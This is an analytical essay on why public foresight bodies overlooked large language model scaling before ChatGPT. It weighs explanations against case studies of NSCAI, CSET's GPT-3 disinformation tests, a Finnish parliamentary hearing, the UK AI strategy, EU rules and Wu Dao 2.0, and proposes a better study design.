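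Smooth progress can produce such a jump. Suppose a task takes ten steps, a single mistake spoils the answer, and the model gets each step right with probability q. Its chance of completing the task is q^10.

| Accuracy on each step | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 95% | 60% |

Someone who looked only at final answers would see almost no change and then a sudden success, even though measuring each step would have shown steady improvement. In real tasks, errors are not independent and a model can sometimes correct itself, but the example suggests that a team that ran its own tests could have seen some abrupt gains coming. GPT-3 also had 13 times as many parameters as the model that got 8% of the sums right, so the jump may have looked more gradual if OpenAI had trained models in between.

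Ganguli and colleagues also showed that a model can have abilities nobody has looked for. They gave language models short descriptions of people arrested in Florida and asked whether each person would reoffend, a task they thought no language model should perform. Nobody had built the models for this, but the largest, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS, a program designed to assess this risk. Smaller versions were less accurate. When the description included race, the largest model was more than twice as likely to wrongly predict reoffending for Black defendants as for white ones.

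This largely excuses a foresight report for not predicting that a language model would pass a particular exam by a particular year, but it is a weaker excuse for leaving out language model progress altogether. Ganguli and colleagues noted that lower loss tends to go with better average performance across many tasks, so an official could reasonably have expected broad improvement without knowing where it would appear first.

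The scaling laws also made companies' behaviour easier to predict. Companies could estimate what a larger model would cost and how much its loss would fall, which made a big investment much less risky. Ganguli and colleagues therefore expected more such models, even though their developers would not fully know what they could do. A ministry could have used the same curves to anticipate this race, without any theory of when a model learns to add.

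### Hindsight and the technologies that disappointed

Anyone who reads the GPT-3 paper now knows what followed, which makes the evidence of 2020 look stronger than it did then. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this hindsight bias in an experiment published in 1975. Participants read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then estimated how likely each of four outcomes had been. Fischhoff told one group nothing about how the war ended, and told each of the other groups that a different one of the four outcomes had occurred. People tended to rate the outcome they had been told as more likely than the uninformed group did, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it.

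The same bias can affect any judgment of old foresight reports, including the scores on the four-step scale. Recorded forecasts are a useful check because they were made before the outcome was known. The superforecasters' figure of 9.7% is a better guide to what a careful generalist believed in 2022 than anyone's memory of finding the trend obvious. A comparable figure from 2020 might well have been lower.

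Selection adds to the problem. People ask why governments overlooked language models because language models succeeded, and seldom ask why a report left out something that came to nothing. The participants in the 2022 tournament made this mistake in the opposite direction on climate technology, as the Forecasting Research Institute found:

- **Hydrogen made with renewable electricity:** experts expected it to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters $4.50. It cost $7.50.
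- **Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air:** experts expected them to remove 600,000 tonnes a year by 2024 and superforecasters 320,000. They removed about 10,000.

These forecasts date from 2022, so they are only indirect evidence of what looked promising in 2020. But they show that informed people could expect too much of one technology and too little of another at the same time. A foresight body in 2020 that believed every enthusiastic forecast would have been right about language models but would have overestimated direct air capture by a factor of 30 or more. The Joint Research Centre's list for 2019 contained 256 weak signals, and no ministry could have prepared for all of them. Language models still deserved more attention than the average weak signal once GPT-3 had borne out the scaling law, though their later success was not certain.

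### Why a scenario needs no confident forecast

Few people expected such fast progress, but a foresight body can include a development in its scenarios without expecting it, since most scenarios in any set will never happen. One of the National Intelligence Council's five scenarios depended on a global food catastrophe, though the council presumably did not think this was the most likely future.

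Suppose, for illustration, that a horizon scanner in 2020 had given continued scaling a 10% chance of transforming office work within ten years. Whether an extra scenario was worth writing would depend on how much it cost and how much an early warning could save.

| Assumption | Illustrative value |
|---|---|
| Chance that language models transform office work by 2030 | 10% |
| Cost of researching and writing the scenario | £200,000 |
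| Chance that ministers act on it | 25% |
| Loss avoided by early preparation, if the change comes | £200 million |
| Spending wasted on preparation, if it does not | £4 million |

The expected saving is 10% × 25% × £200 million, or £5 million. The expected cost is £200,000 for the scenario plus 90% × 25% × £4 million in wasted preparation, or £1.1 million in total. Leaving the scenario out therefore costs the public an expected £3.9 million. With the other figures unchanged, the scenario would be worthwhile at any probability above about 2.4%. Even the 7.2% that superforecasters gave the MMLU result would have been enough if it had been their estimate for office work.

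The result depends heavily on the loss that preparation can avoid. If that loss were less than £44 million, the scenario would not pay for itself at a probability of 10%. Ministers could also ignore the report. If there is a 2% chance that they act on it, the expected gain falls to about £130,000, which is negligible for a large department.

A better objection in defense of the reports that omitted language models is that attention is scarcer than money. Readers can absorb perhaps five scenarios, so a sixth might distract them from the others. Language models should then be compared with the weakest scenario already in the set. But two of the five worlds in *Global Trends 2040* depend largely on relations between the United States and China, so the council could arguably have included language models in one of them as the technology over which the two countries compete. This would not have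 added a scenario or committed anyone to a forecast.

### People who expected scaling to continue

Several people also said in public that larger models would keep getting better, which counts against the view that nearly everyone missed it. OpenAI said so of GPT-2 in February 2019. The next month Richard Sutton, a prominent machine learning researcher, argued in a short essay called *The Bitter Lesson* that seventy years of AI research showed that general methods that use growing computing power eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. He was writing about AI as a whole and did not make a forecast for language models.

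In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, begun in May 2020, the independent writer Gwern Branwen argued that GPT-3's results were strong evidence that much larger networks would keep gaining new abilities. He also argued that most researchers were failing to take this seriously. He relied only on public sources. An official could have made the same argument from the same papers, though a personal website would have been hard to cite in a government report.

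The people who expected much from scaling were a minority, and many of them knew each other's work well. "Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" (2022) lists among its authors Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who had led the work on scaling laws, and Tom Brown and Ben Mann, who had led the work on GPT-3. All four had moved to Anthropic. Counting their papers as independent opinions would exaggerate the support for scaling, just as counting related foresight reports separately exaggerates the failure. In 2022 most language researchers still rejected the strongest claim about what scaling could achieve.

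Companies' spending is harder to dismiss as the opinion of one small circle. About a year after GPT-3, developers publicly announced models of similar size in quick succession. Ganguli and colleagues listed nine, with between 100 and 530 billion parameters, from China, Israel, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Some of the companies may only have wanted prestige, and a company could copy GPT-3 without believing that a model a hundred times larger would be better still. But each had decided that a very large language model was worth several million dollars.

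## Testing the explanations against the public bodies that did notice

Some public bodies, as well as companies, took large language models seriously. In 2021 a university centre and a parliamentary committee tried out GPT-3, a Chinese research institute built a model with ten times as many parameters, and EU governments drafted rules for AI systems without a single purpose. The British government and an American commission published long documents on AI that year. If one of the explanations is right, the organisations that noticed language models should share a feature that the others lacked.

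### What each explanation predicts

If governments asked the wrong experts, organisations with members from AI companies should have noticed scaling before committees of academics or politicians did. If the cause was the framing of AI, an organisation's subject should have mattered more than its members, and organisations concerned with disinformation should have noticed before those concerned with jobs or weapons.

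If aversion to speculation explains the neglect of scaling, authors further from ministers should have written more freely about language models. Those close to ministers should have kept to facts, so they might have described GPT-3 but would have avoided AGI.

If the literature came too late, documents from autumn 2021 should cover language models better than documents from that spring, whoever wrote them. If governments lacked machine learning staff, the organisations that noticed should be the ones that employed people who could test or train a model.

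If nearly everyone missed the importance of scaling, we would expect even people who had seen GPT-3 at work to describe what it could do without asking what a much larger model might do. This explanation doesn't predict who would notice.

### The American commission

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) had a lot of industry experience. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it, and *Joint Written Testimony* (Schmidt, Work and colleagues, 2021) described the commissioners as a diverse group that included technologists, business executives and academics. A 2018 defence bill created the commission, and members of Congress and the defence and commerce secretaries chose the commissioners (The Washington Times, 2021).

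The timing of the research can't have been much of an obstacle. NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (2021) dates from January, about eight months after the GPT-3 paper. According to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021), the commissioners unanimously approved the final version and submitted it on 1 March.

NSCAI's *Final Report* has 16 chapters and makes recommendations to the president and Congress on AI and national security. The draft opens with emerging threats, the foundations of defence, warfare, autonomous weapons and intelligence. Congress had asked about national security, and having a chair from Google did not change the commission's remit. Chapter headings are little evidence of what the commissioners knew about GPT-3, so the comparison below uses this case only for its membership, remit and date.

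### The Georgetown tests

CSET, the Georgetown think tank, could choose its own subjects. Its report *Truth, Lies, and Automation* (Buchanan, Lohn and colleagues, May 2021) tested whether GPT-3 could write disinformation. CSET had the technical staff to do this, and at one time employed an engineer who specialised in language processing. OpenAI also gave it free access to GPT-3, which the public could not yet use.

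The team tried GPT-3 on six tasks. It did best at producing many short messages on one theme, such as climate change denial, with little human involvement. It also wrote medium-length stories to fit a given worldview, though it needed extra training to do this consistently. It was reasonably good at rewriting news articles from a new perspective, and it easily imitated the style of the QAnon conspiracy theory.

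For the other two tasks, people worked with the model. A person working with GPT-3 could take just minutes to write credible messages aimed at members of a particular race or religion. The team also showed survey respondents five short messages that GPT-3 had written and people had selected. Among those respondents, the share opposed to sanctions on China doubled.

CSET called its results a "low-end estimate" of what systems like GPT-3 could offer, because users with more money, more technical skill and fewer scruples might achieve more. It also thought foreign governments could almost certainly find the computing power to train and run such a system. Both points are about who might use such a model, and the published summary doesn't forecast what larger models could do. Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021) quoted the finding that "no currently existing autonomous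 system" could replace the whole of Russia's Internet Research Agency, which ran the disinformation campaign around the 2016 US election. That wording leaves open what a later system could do.

The researchers could have examined the effects of scaling because, according to Breaking Defense (2021), they experimented with both GPT-2 and GPT-3. Giving both models the same prompt can show what a hundredfold increase in parameters achieves. The summary is on step 2 of the four-step scale, although it works out the consequences of GPT-3 more thoroughly than any of the general foresight reports did. This thoroughness does not raise its rating, because step 4 requires working out the consequences of model growth.

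### The Finnish hearing

The Finnish parliament's Committee for the Future consists of members of parliament, and its remit covers almost anything that may matter later. In 2021 it questioned GPT-3 in a meeting, according to the Parliament of Finland's *Committee for the Future heard AI probably as the first parliamentary committee* (2021). The announcement is dated 4/9/2021, probably meaning 9 April. *The status and uses of discursive AI*, a project record from EPTA, a network of European parliamentary technology assessment bodies, dates the start of the committee's work on the subject to April.

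The committee's experts had prepared two "personalities" for GPT-3, called Muskie and Saara. Members asked questions aloud and then by chat, and the experts typed them on a shared screen. Most of the questions were about the causes of poverty, unemployment, education and the role of technology in sustainable development, because the committee was preparing a report on the UN's goals for 2030. The aim was to see how the system handled such problems, and nobody expected the best possible answers. Joakim Strand, the chair, called the session "one of the most interesting meetings ever".

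The committee wanted to know whether AI could supply views and counterarguments like a human expert, and planned to commission a report written entirely by AI. It also consulted experts on AI-assisted foresight for its *Statement of the Committee* (2021) on the EU's strategic foresight. In March 2022 it published *AI solutions now and in the future* (2022), which reproduces the conversations with GPT-3 word for word and discusses the threats and opportunities. Later that year Risto Linturi gave an AI demonstration at a world summit of similar committees. His *Introduction and remarks on the AI demonstration* (2022) explains that GPT-3 wrote the speech, and that two other programs illustrated it and animated a talking head to deliver it.

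According to its record, the project covered disinformation, including deepfakes and AI that poses as people on social media, as well as the use of AI as a foresight tool. But the hearing was mostly about whether the system could help the committee do its job.

The announcement gives GPT-3's size as 170 billion parameters, which is slightly too low, and calls it the most advanced system of its kind. It does not compare GPT-3 with GPT-2 or discuss what a larger successor might do. The committee exists to consider the future, and it had found the technology, used it and planned further experiments, but its announcement also reaches only step 2.

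### The British strategy

Most of the explanations predict that the UK Government's *National AI Strategy* would cover language models. It came out in September 2021, 16 months after the GPT-3 paper. The AI Council, which had members from DeepMind and Microsoft, played a central role in gathering the evidence for it. The drafters were also worried about deepfakes and targeted misinformation from authoritarian regimes.

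The drafters mentioned language modelling once, in a list of the past decade's advances, as something already in routine use alongside vision and speech. They did not mention GPT-3, LLMs or foundation models, but they gave AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, its own box and included news about it from July 2021. This may be partly because AlphaFold was British. The drafters wanted to present the country as an AI superpower, and an American model did not support that aim.

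The drafters came closer to the subject on computing power, which they called "a dominant trend in AI breakthroughs of the past decade". They noted a growing gap between large companies and researchers, and announced a review of how much computing capacity Britain needed. The same pages link to OpenAI's 2018 post on compute, so someone who worked on the strategy probably knew how fast training compute had been growing. But the drafters discussed compute as a resource that British researchers and firms might lack, and did not ask what models trained with far more of it would be able to do. The strategy reaches step 2.

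The UK Government wrote much more boldly about AGI. It recalled that earlier promises about AI had always remained "about 20 years away", but said it must watch how the technology develops and take the possibility of AGI seriously. It said it must also take seriously the long-term risk from "non-aligned" AGI, meaning AGI whose goals conflict with human ones. It promised to set up horizon scanning for AI safety within about six months and to monitor progress in AI more precisely and promptly. Two cabinet ministers signed the document's foreword.

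In the web version of the UK Government's *National AI Strategy*, the footnotes to the AGI passage cite a 2016 magazine article, Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, and a 2021 paper on AI ethics by GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. The strategy does not connect AGI with the scaling laws or GPT-3. It takes up a general concern about advanced AI without the measurements that would have made part of that concern more concrete.

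This also shows that Macon-Cooney and colleagues were right to complain that the government's strategy hardly mentioned LLMs, but at best half right to say the same of AGI. The strategy has more than 60 pages and names AGI only five times, in two passages, but in them the government took an explicit position on AGI and made commitments based on that position.

### Rules in Brussels and a model in Beijing

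EU governments noticed general-purpose systems for a legal reason. In April 2021 the European Commission proposed to regulate AI largely according to each system's intended purpose, but a language model has no single intended purpose. In November 2021 the Slovenian presidency of the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate laws, circulated a compromise text with a new article on general purpose AI. Under that article, putting such a system on the market would not by itself have made it subject to the rules.

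The negotiators thus created the category missing from the graphic in *Global Trends 2040*. They did so in a document close to ministers, without any special concern about disinformation. But the article did not include a rate of improvement, which a definition doesn't require.

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence is a research institute supported by China's science ministry and the Beijing city government. In June 2021 it presented Wu Dao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3. Wu Dao 2.0 uses only some of its parameters for each token, so it needs much less compute than the comparison with GPT-3 suggests.

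Even so, a state-backed body had paid for a very large model, which is stronger evidence of belief in scaling than a paragraph in a report, although prestige could also explain the project. We can infer little about foresight from it, because the institute's job was research. Chinese officials who planned for the future of schools or offices may have known as little about language models as their counterparts elsewhere.

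### How the predictions fare

The table sets out the features on which the predictions depend.

| Case | Members from AI companies | Subject | Distance from ministers | Date (2021) | Technical staff | Larger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSCAI | Chair formerly led Google | National security | Independent commission | March | Technologists among its members | Not compared |
| CSET | None among the named authors | Disinformation | University | May | Yes | No forecast in the summary |
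| Finnish committee | None, all members of parliament | The future in general, with some work on deepfakes | Parliament | Probably April | Experts who could set up GPT-3 | Not mentioned |
| UK strategy | Yes, through the AI Council | Growth, skills and regulation | Ministers signed it | September | Government planned to assess its expertise | Past growth in compute only |
| Council of the EU | None, national governments | Law | Governments negotiated it | November | Not evident in the text | Not mentioned |
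| Beijing Academy | Research institute | AI research | State-backed | June | Yes | Built one |

Of the explanations, the view that governments asked the wrong experts holds up worst. Company employees advised on the British strategy, which does not mention LLMs, while a committee of Finnish politicians spent a meeting questioning GPT-3. A weaker version of the view is still plausible, because CSET needed OpenAI to give it access. Contact with a company may have mattered more than giving its employees seats on a committee.

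The evidence also counts against the view that the literature came too late. The British strategy came out four months after CSET's report but has far less about language models. Neither CSET nor the Finnish committee had to wait for journals, because they could try the model themselves. But all six cases came after GPT-3, so organisations may have needed to see a system working before they took an interest.

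The evidence for aversion to speculation is mixed. CSET and the Finnish committee were further from ministers than the drafters in London and Brussels, and they wrote more about GPT-3, as this explanation predicts. But British ministers put their names to a document that discussed AGI and left out GPT-3, which anyone could read about. Cautious officials would have done the reverse. Distance from ministers probably mattered for another reason. CSET could spend months on one program, while the British drafters had to cover visas, semiconductors, health data and much else.

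These cases support the framing explanation, though not quite in the form predicted. Concern about disinformation was not enough to make an organisation notice large language models, since the British drafters shared it. The organisations that did notice had specific questions to answer. Analysts at CSET wanted to know what GPT-3 could do for a propagandist, Finnish politicians wanted to know whether it could replace an expert witness, and EU negotiators had to decide who was responsible for a system with many uses. The British drafters asked how the country could lead in AI, which was too broad a question to lead them to any particular model.

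These cases slightly support the staffing explanation. CSET and the Beijing Academy could not have done their work without their technical staff. The Finnish committee needed only a few experts who could write prompts, so noticing GPT-3 took little expertise, though measuring how fast such models improve would have taken more.

The view that nearly everyone missed the importance of scaling fits this evidence best. CSET's summary, the Finnish announcement, the British strategy and the EU text contain no projection of what larger language models would do. Andrew Lohn, one of CSET's authors, argued the following January that the growth in training compute would soon slow. But the framing explanation predicts much the same result, since people who test a model for a present use need not ask about its successor. The Beijing Academy and the companies building models of similar size are also exceptions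 to the view that nearly everyone missed it.

### Why six cases cannot settle it

CSET had technical staff, worked on disinformation and was far from ministers. Three explanations therefore correctly predict its interest in GPT-3, and its case doesn't help in choosing between them. The Finnish committee and the British strategy are more useful tests because some of the explanations predict them incorrectly.

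Most of the cases were also included because the organisation had noticed something, which can make an irrelevant feature look important. Suppose that 80 organisations wrote about the future of AI in 2021, 60 with technical staff and 20 without, and that one in ten of each group noticed language models. Six of the eight that noticed would then have technical staff. Someone who looked only at those eight would probably conclude that staff mattered, although they made no difference. To test whether staff mattered, a researcher also has to count the organisations that did not notice language models.

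### A better study

A better study would collect every foresight report that public bodies published between January 2019 and the release of ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, including reports that do not mention AI. The researchers should set the rules for inclusion in advance so that they can't drop awkward cases. They should also treat reports from bodies that work closely together as a group.

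An assistant would then remove the names of organisations, lists of contributors and publication dates from the reports so that one team could score them without knowing who wrote them. The scorers would record the step each report reached and, separately, whether it discussed the consequences of existing models, because the four-step scale handles such discussion badly in CSET's case. A second team would record each organisation's members, staff, remit and distance from ministers without reading the reports. At the end, the scorers should guess where each report came from. If they often guess correctly, removing those details did not hide who wrote the reports.

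Two people should score every report, and the researchers should measure how much the scorers agree beyond chance, because simple agreement can be misleading when few reports mention language models. If each scorer finds a mention in 10% of reports, they would agree 82% of the time by chance alone (0.9² + 0.1²). Agreement of 90% would then achieve only 44% of the possible improvement over chance ((0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82)).

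A harder problem is that there may be too few comparable reports. Suppose 10% of reports without industry advisers mention language models, compared with 30% of reports with them. Researchers would need about 60 reports of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level, and many more to separate several overlapping features. They could learn more from a small number of reports by following single organisations over time, for example by comparing successive editions of the same report before and after a change in staff.

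The scorers should also look for technologies that later disappointed, such as machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. An organisation that lists hundreds of developments will eventually include language models, and deserves less credit than one that selects a few and is usually right. Including the failures would also reduce hindsight bias.

Published text cannot show why something is missing. Researchers would need to interview the reports' writers and see drafts and other departments' comments, which they could request under freedom of information laws. If an early draft of a foresight report had a paragraph on GPT-3 and a reviewer cut it as too speculative, that would be direct evidence for aversion to speculation. If no draft mentioned GPT-3, researchers could ask the writers whether they had heard of it at the time.
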